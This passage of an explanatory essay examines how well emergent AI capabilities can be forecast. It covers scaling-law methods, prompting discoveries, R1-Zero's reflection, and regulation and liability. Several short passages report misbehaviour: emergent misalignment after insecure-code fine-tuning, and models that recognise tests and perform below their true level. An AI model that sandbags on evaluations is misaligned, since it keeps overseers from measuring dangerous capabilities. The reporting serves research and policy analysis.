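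Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. In his review of the results, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged that the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. In the comments, one Hypermind participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did.

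In a later survey, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) compares their median forecasts with the results. The table shows four of these medians alongside the forecasts from 2021.

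| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
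| Cybench | cybersecurity competitions | end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The 2025 forecasts were much closer, but not necessarily because people had become better forecasters. The benchmarks were different, and scores on some had already begun to climb. On FrontierMath, a single OpenAI model, o3, raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent at around the time of the survey. The largest miss in percentage points was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that many respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might look alarming, so their forecasts may have been partly about what companies would disclose.

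Respondents also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One event is not enough to show that 30 per cent was wrong. But many respondents had explained their reasoning, and they had wrongly expected that models would not give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

### Counting rare successes

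A small model that succeeds at a task very rarely may score zero on an ordinary test. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) solved this with PassUntil, a method that samples answers to a question until r of them are right and estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r at 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 attempts. With r set at 1, a model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated pass rate of 0.005 per cent.

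Once they could measure such low rates, Hu and colleagues could fit a curve to them:

pass rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

This power law has the same form as OpenAI's, with the number of parameters, N, in place of compute. Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the pass rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, the predicted pass rate was 5.987 per cent and the actual rate was 5.990 per cent, a relative error of 0.05 per cent.

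That was the best of four results. With a second set of models, trained on a different mixture of data, the same procedure was off by about 3 per cent on HumanEval, 2 per cent on questions about dates, and 19 per cent on guessing films from emojis. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in compute. Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. A model with a 6 per cent pass rate still fails most of the time, so they had not yet predicted a change from failure to success.

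PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing can still succeed by guessing. Hu and colleagues also found that performance improved faster and faster relative to their formula on five of eight BIG-bench tasks that involve picking up an unusual pattern from the prompt. They fitted curves to these results afterwards and did not try to predict them.

They first considered whether tasks with several steps might cause the acceleration, but showed that their formula implies the opposite. Progress is quick while the easy steps improve, then slows because the hardest step limits performance on the whole task. They suggested instead that a network may contain more than one mechanism for the same task, and that the better one may be too weak in small models to affect the score. The table gives an invented example with two mechanisms.

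| Relative model size (N) | Mechanism A, exp(−8N^(−0.2)) | Mechanism B, exp(−40/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | effectively 0 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4% | 67% |

A forecaster with models up to size 1 would see only mechanism A. They could measure it perfectly and still predict a score of 4 per cent for a model of size 100 that actually scores at least 67 per cent. Hu and colleagues admit that they have tested this explanation only superficially, by showing that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better. If it is right, more precise measurement won't be enough to predict performance on such tasks, because the small models' scores contain almost no trace of the mechanism that produces the large models' scores.

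### Borrowing other builders' models

Training a series of models just to make a forecast is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead. Some families get more capability from the same compute than others, so Ruan and colleagues described each model by its scores on ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. These scores tend to rise together. One weighted combination of them accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three together account for about 97 per cent.

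Let S stand for a model's values on these three combinations, and p for its score on some other task. The method assumes that

S ≈ θ ln C + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β·S + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, but β and α do not. The lower formula describes an S-shaped curve that all the families share. With dozens of models, researchers can see the steep part of that curve, where a single family with three or four sizes might have no models.

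In the main backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then checked it against 30 stronger ones. The tests included four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The predictions were much closer than those from compute alone, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than guessing. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to use a lower cut-off because many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

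GPT-4 already existed, so that was another backtest. But Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas remained accurate, which is stronger evidence because nobody could have adjusted them to suit models that had not come out.

This is still not a forecast from before training, because the formula for p uses the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. A builder could estimate those scores from compute with the formula for S, but any error in the estimate would carry over into the forecast. The method is better suited to the period just after training, when a builder has the model's scores on standard tests and wants to know what else it can probably do.

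### Moving the threshold

Forecasting is harder when every existing model still does no better than guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) handled this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models could do the task once fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on more examples allowed still weaker models to do it.

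They turned this into a forecasting method by fine-tuning small models on different numbers of examples and fitting

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k(ln D)^α + c

L is the model's loss after pre-training, B is the score from guessing, D is the number of examples, and E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise. The prediction of when an ordinary model will start to succeed uses the number of examples in a prompt as D.

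They fitted the formulas to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter open model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was well within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later copies to see how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU, they could still predict the threshold using models trained on about a quarter of the compute needed to pass it (a factor of 4.3). The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

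Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. If the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues applies even roughly here, using five times as much compute at around 10²² FLOPs lowers the loss by about that amount. A prediction could therefore count as a success even if its error was larger than the gap it was meant to extrapolate across.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast beyond existing models. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of problems at the first attempt on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta did not build a Llama 2 of that size.

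Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would eventually cause, or bring out something the model has already learned. They also expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those agents perform.

### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the probability a model gives to the right answer improves smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains this by tracing how researchers calculate the score. A model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a question. Researchers keep only the probabilities of the listed options, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the most probable option as the model's answer.

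On a question with two options, a small model might give the right one a probability of 2 per cent and the wrong one 1 per cent, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model might give them 4 and 6 per cent. The right answer's probability has doubled, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67 to 40 per cent, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores on multiple-choice tests followed training compute in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated above 0.75 with compute on about 90 per cent of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, that share fell to about 40 per cent. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy, and using the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore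 them. This qualifies the argument about metrics in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which had the same lead author, because replacing accuracy with a continuous metric may remove a jump without making the score easy to predict. A builder also has to predict how probable the wrong options will become, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible.

### How far ahead the methods reach

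Later work measured more directly how forecasts get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a backtest that used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most. For the models and benchmark tested, forecasts were useful when the models used for prediction had at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. When they all had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

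| Forecast by | Target | Reach in training compute | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | groups of HumanEval problems | 1,000 times | forecasts recorded before training ended |
| Hu and colleagues | HumanEval and two BIG-bench tasks | about 2.6 times | one larger model of their own |
| Snell and colleagues | threshold on four benchmarks | 1.9 to 4.3 times | backtest |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | pass rate on one benchmark | about 100 times | backtest |

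The forecasts that extrapolate furthest are for capabilities that small models already have to a slight degree. Snell and colleagues say their own forecasts fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation because they started from models that could not yet do the task at all. A builder can therefore be very good at predicting improvement and still have little idea when a capability will first appear. All four rows of the table also concern tasks that somebody had already chosen to forecast.

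### The same plan, different results

Even a builder with good methods and a complete list of tasks would face some uncertainty, because two training runs that follow the same plan can produce models with different capabilities. Zhao and colleagues found this on addition and MMLU. They also trained 250 networks at each size on a counting task. With one random seed, performance rose almost in a straight line as size increased, while with another it stayed low and then jumped. Two builders using the same data and settings but different seeds could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about whether counting was emergent.

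An experiment on English grammar by Zhao and colleagues suggests why results can split so sharply. They trained networks to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer networks got everything right, but some got everything wrong because they consistently followed the simpler rule. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule fully.

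In these experiments, some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did. In the addition task, a few networks succeeded with as few as three layers. A builder could therefore get some early warning by training copies of a small model and looking for rare successes, but this might take many copies. If 5 per cent of runs succeed at a given size, a builder who trains ten copies has a 60 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. With a hundred copies, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

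Baherwani and colleagues built on this work by studying when a capability appears during training. The timing varied with the random starting values for completing patterns and working out which person in a sentence receives something, as well as for repeated sequences. A builder who stops training at a fixed point may therefore get the capability in one run but not in another.

Their causal test, which inserted later attention patterns into an earlier copy of a model, showed that the earlier copy already had most of what it needed for the task but did not attend to the right tokens. In a further experiment that supports this, they trained small models to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on its neighbours in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the relevant cells,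 the models learned the task almost immediately. The rule was the same for short and long rows, but the relevant cells were harder to find in a long row.

How hard a task is for people may therefore be a poor predictor of when a model will learn it. The length of the text the model has to search may matter more than the complexity of the rule. But these experiments used very simple tasks and language models with fewer than a billion parameters, so Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models learn more sophisticated capabilities in the same way.

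### Features that form before the loss falls

If a neural network begins to learn a task before it can do it, builders might be able to foresee the capability by examining the network's internals. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ten tasks, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a graph. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell steeply.

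Naidu and colleagues looked for intermediate results that a standard method would need, such as the carried digit in addition. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each one from the model's internal activity. For several tasks, including addition and multiplication, the probes found some intermediate results while the loss was still nearly flat. The researchers call these "quiet features" because the model learns them before its answers noticeably improve.

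To find out whether the models used these features, the researchers erased them. Erasing the carry in 16-digit binary addition raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random part of the internal activity made almost no difference. Other features mattered less consistently. Erasing the next digit of the first number had no effect in 16-digit addition but a large one in 32-digit addition. These models had already mastered addition, so the test shows that they relied on the carry, but not that learning it early caused the later fall in loss.

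Quiet features are promising evidence for forecasters because they can appear while scores and loss show no progress. But a builder has to know what to look for, and nobody has a list of the intermediate results for turning a browser flaw into a working attack, as textbooks do for addition. In the addition models, many quiet features became harder to detect again after the loss fell, so failing to find one in a larger model would not show that the model lacked the capability.

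### Ahead of trend in 2026

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It reported less evidence of a practical gain in finding them. Anthropic had described the model in April, so by this estimate an outsider following the trend could have foreseen this level of skill but would have expected it in about November. The estimate came after the model, though, and it doesn't establish what Anthropic had expected.

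A steady average gives little information about any particular skill, because one skill can improve faster than the rest. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. If people inside the company disagree about why progress speeds up, they will find it hard to forecast the next departure from the trend.

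### Asking experts before they know

Researchers can measure how surprising a result is by asking people before publishing it. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They gave other researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. These other researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

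This survey is better evidence than a builder's later recollection of surprise, because the respondents did not know which results were real. However, it concerns a tendency rather than a capability. The surprise was that training on bad code made GPT-4o inclined to produce sentences about enslaving humans, which nobody doubted it could do. The survey was also easier than most forecasting, because the real results were on the list and respondents did not have to think of them.

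## Capabilities found after training, and what developers are asked to foresee

Forecasters usually check their predictions against tests that builders run soon after training, but people sometimes discover a capability much later. To decide whether such a capability is emergent, it helps to distinguish when the model acquired it, when someone first elicited it, and when the builder learned of it.

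A capability depends on stated conditions, including the prompt. If a new prompt gets better answers from a model whose parameters have not changed since 2020, the same prompt would have worked in 2020. The model already had the capability, but people had not discovered it. Fine-tuning is a less clear case because it changes the parameters, so it may add a skill rather than reveal one. A model connected to a calculator is a new system, and that system's capabilities date from when someone connected the two.

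Under the foresight-based definition, a capability is emergent if nobody foresaw it before training, whether people find it on the first day of testing or two years later. Late discovery is only weak evidence that nobody foresaw the capability, since a builder may expect it without testing for it, or test for it and keep the result private.

### "Let's think step by step"

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. About two years later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding one sentence to the prompt greatly improved its reasoning. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then fed that reasoning back to the model, asked for the final answer, and took the first number it wrote. The method is called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, where "zero-shot" means that the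 prompt contains no worked examples.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps.

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With eight worked examples that show the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.3 billion parameters | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
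| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The best-known result is the rise from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent in the last row. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the same model went from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. But that model, text-davinci-002, is a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, partly on data from 2021. For the original model, the sentence raised the score from 3.3 to 19.0 per cent, a large improvement, though the model still got about four problems in five wrong.

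Kojima and colleagues also tried other sentences with text-davinci-002. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5 per cent accuracy, while "It's a beautiful day" gave 13.1 per cent, lower than with no added sentence. So the gain came from encouraging the model to reason.

Another of their checks shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But when the researchers changed only the words they used to ask for the final answer, the model scored 54.3 per cent without step-by-step reasoning, so the low score had come from the form of its answers. On MultiArith, the same change made little difference, so the gain there was real.

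It is hard to give an exact date for when the capability was elicited. Kojima and colleagues note that Reynolds and McDonell had published a similar sentence in 2021, with a simple arithmetic problem but no measurements across tasks. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* described a program that searched for better prompts. The program found a longer version of the sentence that raised text-davinci-002's scores to 82.0 per cent on MultiArith and 43.0 per cent on GSM8K. The score from each new prompt is a minimum for what the model can do. More generally, CSET notes that a test can show that a capability is present but usually cannot show that it is absent.

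It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of this capability. Kojima and colleagues worked at the University of Tokyo and Google, so outsiders may have known about it first, though OpenAI could have found something similar without announcing it. If OpenAI did not expect GPT-3 to reason this way, the capability was emergent for OpenAI in 2020, before anyone had seen it.

Under the scale-based definition, this task became emergent in 2022 because of a new prompt, without anyone training a new model. Given the question alone, all four sizes of GPT-3 scored below 4 per cent, so the largest showed no ability that the others lacked. With the step-by-step sentence added, it clearly did. Word in Context, by contrast, became an emergent task when Google trained PaLM.

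### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a new kind of behaviour in its model R1-Zero. DeepSeek had made it by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, directly to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company rewarded only correct final answers and the required layout, and gave the model no examples of good reasoning to copy.

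For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then compared the reward r for each answer with the rewards for the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Ignoring layout, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally.

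R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one answer it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. The researchers called it an aha moment for them as well, and reported a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait".

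That increase came after about step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the researchers say that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. A longer answer has more room for reconsidering, so DeepSeek may have caused part of the increase by raising the limit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, then gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from before the reinforcement learning. A fair number of its answers contained phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. They also found a flaw in the training formula that could explain some of the increase in answer length. The formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer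 receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one.

Other work found the same behaviour in other pre-trained models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested whether models could recover when given reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and found this kind of reflection throughout pre-training. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a small pre-trained model reflected on its own answers far less often than a version fine-tuned for reasoning, but that the pre-trained model's internal activity already differed between reflective and unreflective states.

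Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on pre-trained models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" still appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, 13 of 14 models began to use it. In the open model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pre-training that included such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to nearly 13.

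The one exception was a 4-billion-parameter model that had used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens and afterwards used it about once in 3,400, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that it had already learned the word from its pre-training data, but those data are not public.

Counting "wait" is a poor way to measure self-correction, since many models became far more accurate without using the word. Kou and colleagues therefore also planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and recorded whether a model detected them. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at telling the planted errors from correct steps, but it was also more likely to flag any step as wrong. So there is good evidence that self-reflection did not originate with R1-Zero, but it is less clear how much reinforcement learning improved it.

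DeepSeek's researchers may not have foreseen that the model would reflect more often, but they probably could have. They say they skipped worked examples because they thought unrestricted reinforcement learning would "better incentivize the emergence of novel reasoning capabilities", so they expected new reasoning of some kind, though perhaps not this kind. They also had the base model, and anyone who had read a few hundred of its answers could have predicted that it would reflect more often if doing so earned rewards.

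| An ability is emergent if | Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 | Self-reflection in R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| the builder did not foresee it | yes, if OpenAI had not expected it | partly: DeepSeek expected new reasoning in general |
| smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | yes, with the right prompt | does not apply, because researchers compared training stages and not sizes |
| nothing in the training data taught it | very probably not | very probably not |
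| a short description of the network's new organisation predicts it | unknown | unknown |

### The unexpected capabilities problem

Regulators face a practical difficulty because a company may release a model before anyone knows what it can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and summarise it as "Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected". They argue that particular skills can improve suddenly as models grow, and that there are too many possible tasks to test, as Ganguli and colleagues had argued. They add that people find ways to get more out of a model after its release, including fine-tuning, step-by-step prompts, automated searches for better prompts, and tools such as search engines.

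The word "undetected" extends the problem beyond forecasting, because a builder who could not predict a capability before training might still find it before release. Failing to find it is more serious, because by the time someone discovers it, other people may have the model or one like it. Anderljung and colleagues note that about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed it on many benchmarks. When Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Kojima and colleagues published their prompt two years after GPT-3's announcement. If it had unlocked something dangerous, OpenAI could not have solved the problem by withdrawing GPT-3.

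Anderljung and colleagues propose rules for models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown that they do. Developers would test for these capabilities before release, let outside experts examine the model, and repeat the assessment when someone finds a new way to improve it. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that developers assess risks before training and avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Forecasts have been less reliable across larger gaps in training compute, which gives some support for smaller jumps.

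### Official and company rules

The term also appears in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its glossary defines emergent capabilities as those that appear unexpectedly during training and that people would struggle to forecast "even with full information about the training setup". This definition specifies what information the forecaster has but doesn't limit how much computation they can use.

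In their chapter on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues use the term for sudden jumps, such as when models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The example doesn't fit the glossary well, because the jump came from prompting after training. A regulator who relied on the glossary might watch training runs closely and miss improvements of this kind.

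Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a model, and that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Tests can also miss a capability that the tester is looking for. Some models can now tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their true level. Good tests take time as well. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release for researchers to prepare and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. (It did not seem to.)

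In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Bengio and colleagues describe these as mostly "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. The company doesn't have to predict the capability before training, but it must have thought of it when writing the framework and must detect it afterwards. The safeguards therefore apply when a model scores surprisingly high on a listed danger, but not when it has a dangerous capability that nobody listed. The companies also differ in which risks they list and where they set the thresholds.

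Several companies went further in 2025 and added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Requiring safeguards in such cases works better for unforeseen capabilities, because the company has to act while it is still uncertain.

The European Union's AI Act partly avoids the need to predict capabilities by using training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Regulators can apply this threshold without knowing what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that compute thresholds may become less effective, because developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computation when it answers. They count the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among several new instruments that make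 transparency, testing and incident reporting more standard. Incident reports matter most for capabilities that people discover late, since developers can learn from them what users have already found.

### What a developer should have foreseen

To decide whether someone was negligent, courts generally ask what a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen, which can differ from what the defendant foresaw. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent person.

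This standard is closer to the best available forecast than to the builder's own, and it can be stricter than usual industry practice. In the American case of the *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might still be liable even if its competitors tested their models just as little.

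What a developer should foresee depends on what is known at the time. In 2020, nobody could reasonably have expected OpenAI to know that a particular sentence would improve GPT-3's reasoning. After Kojima and colleagues published it, a developer that tested a model for dangerous skills with only bare questions would have been ignoring a well-known method. Developers should also expect people to find better prompts, even if they cannot say which, and could allow for this by treating a score slightly below a danger threshold as having crossed it.

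Legal foreseeability also depends less on detail than most definitions of emergence do. Courts usually ask whether a general kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to attack browsers, but a developer that makes a model much better at programming can reasonably expect it to get better at hacking too. A capability could therefore be emergent because nobody predicted the model's score, even though the harm it caused was legally foreseeable.

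It is uncertain how courts will apply these ideas to AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Anderljung and colleagues add that liability is easier to establish for narrow models because of the developer's state of mind. When researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, and they could not call the result unexpected. The developer of a general-purpose model can more plausibly say it had no such use in mind.

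### Whether it pays not to look

If a developer is responsible only for capabilities that it foresaw, it has a reason to avoid finding out what its models can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of having a dangerous skill, and that testing for it costs $1 million. If the test finds the skill, safeguards cost another $10 million and prevent any harm. Without safeguards, the skill has a 20 per cent chance of causing $500 million of damage. Testing then costs an average of $1.5 million ($1 million plus 5 per cent of $10 million). Not testing leads to an average of $5 million of damage (0.05 × 0.2 × $500 million), but the developer isn't responsible for damage it didn't foresee.

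| Rule (invented figures) | Developer's average cost if it tests | Developer's average cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for skills it knew about or expected | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Liable for skills it should have foreseen | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| The same, but victims can prove the cause in only one case in five | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| The same, plus a $2 million fine for having no record of a test | $1.5 million | $3 million |

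Under the rule in the top row, a developer saves money by not testing, even though testing would benefit everyone else. Making the developer liable for what it should have foreseen removes that advantage, but only if victims can usually prove what caused their harm. A duty to test and keep records does not depend on such proof, because a regulator can check whether a record exists before anyone is harmed.

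The worry is therefore justified for laws that base responsibility on what the developer actually foresaw. It is a weaker objection to defining emergence by foresight, since a regulator can call a capability emergent and still penalise the developer for failing to look for it. The definition may help by making clear that somebody has to establish what the developer expected.

A duty to record forecasts would create its own problems. If a company wrote that a model had a 15 per cent chance of learning to attack power stations, that estimate could later be evidence against the company, so few companies would volunteer one. If the law required estimates, a cautious company might protect itself by giving every listed danger a 30 per cent chance. A regulator could discourage this by comparing many forecasts with what happened and penalising inaccurate ones, but that would take years of results.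 It could also protect honest forecasts from use in court, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

No such duty would make a company write down a danger that nobody had imagined. Outside testers can widen the range of questions asked, as can rewards for people who report flaws, which several developers already offer. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far about how well these and other risk-management practices work, partly because few companies report incidents in a way that lets anyone check.
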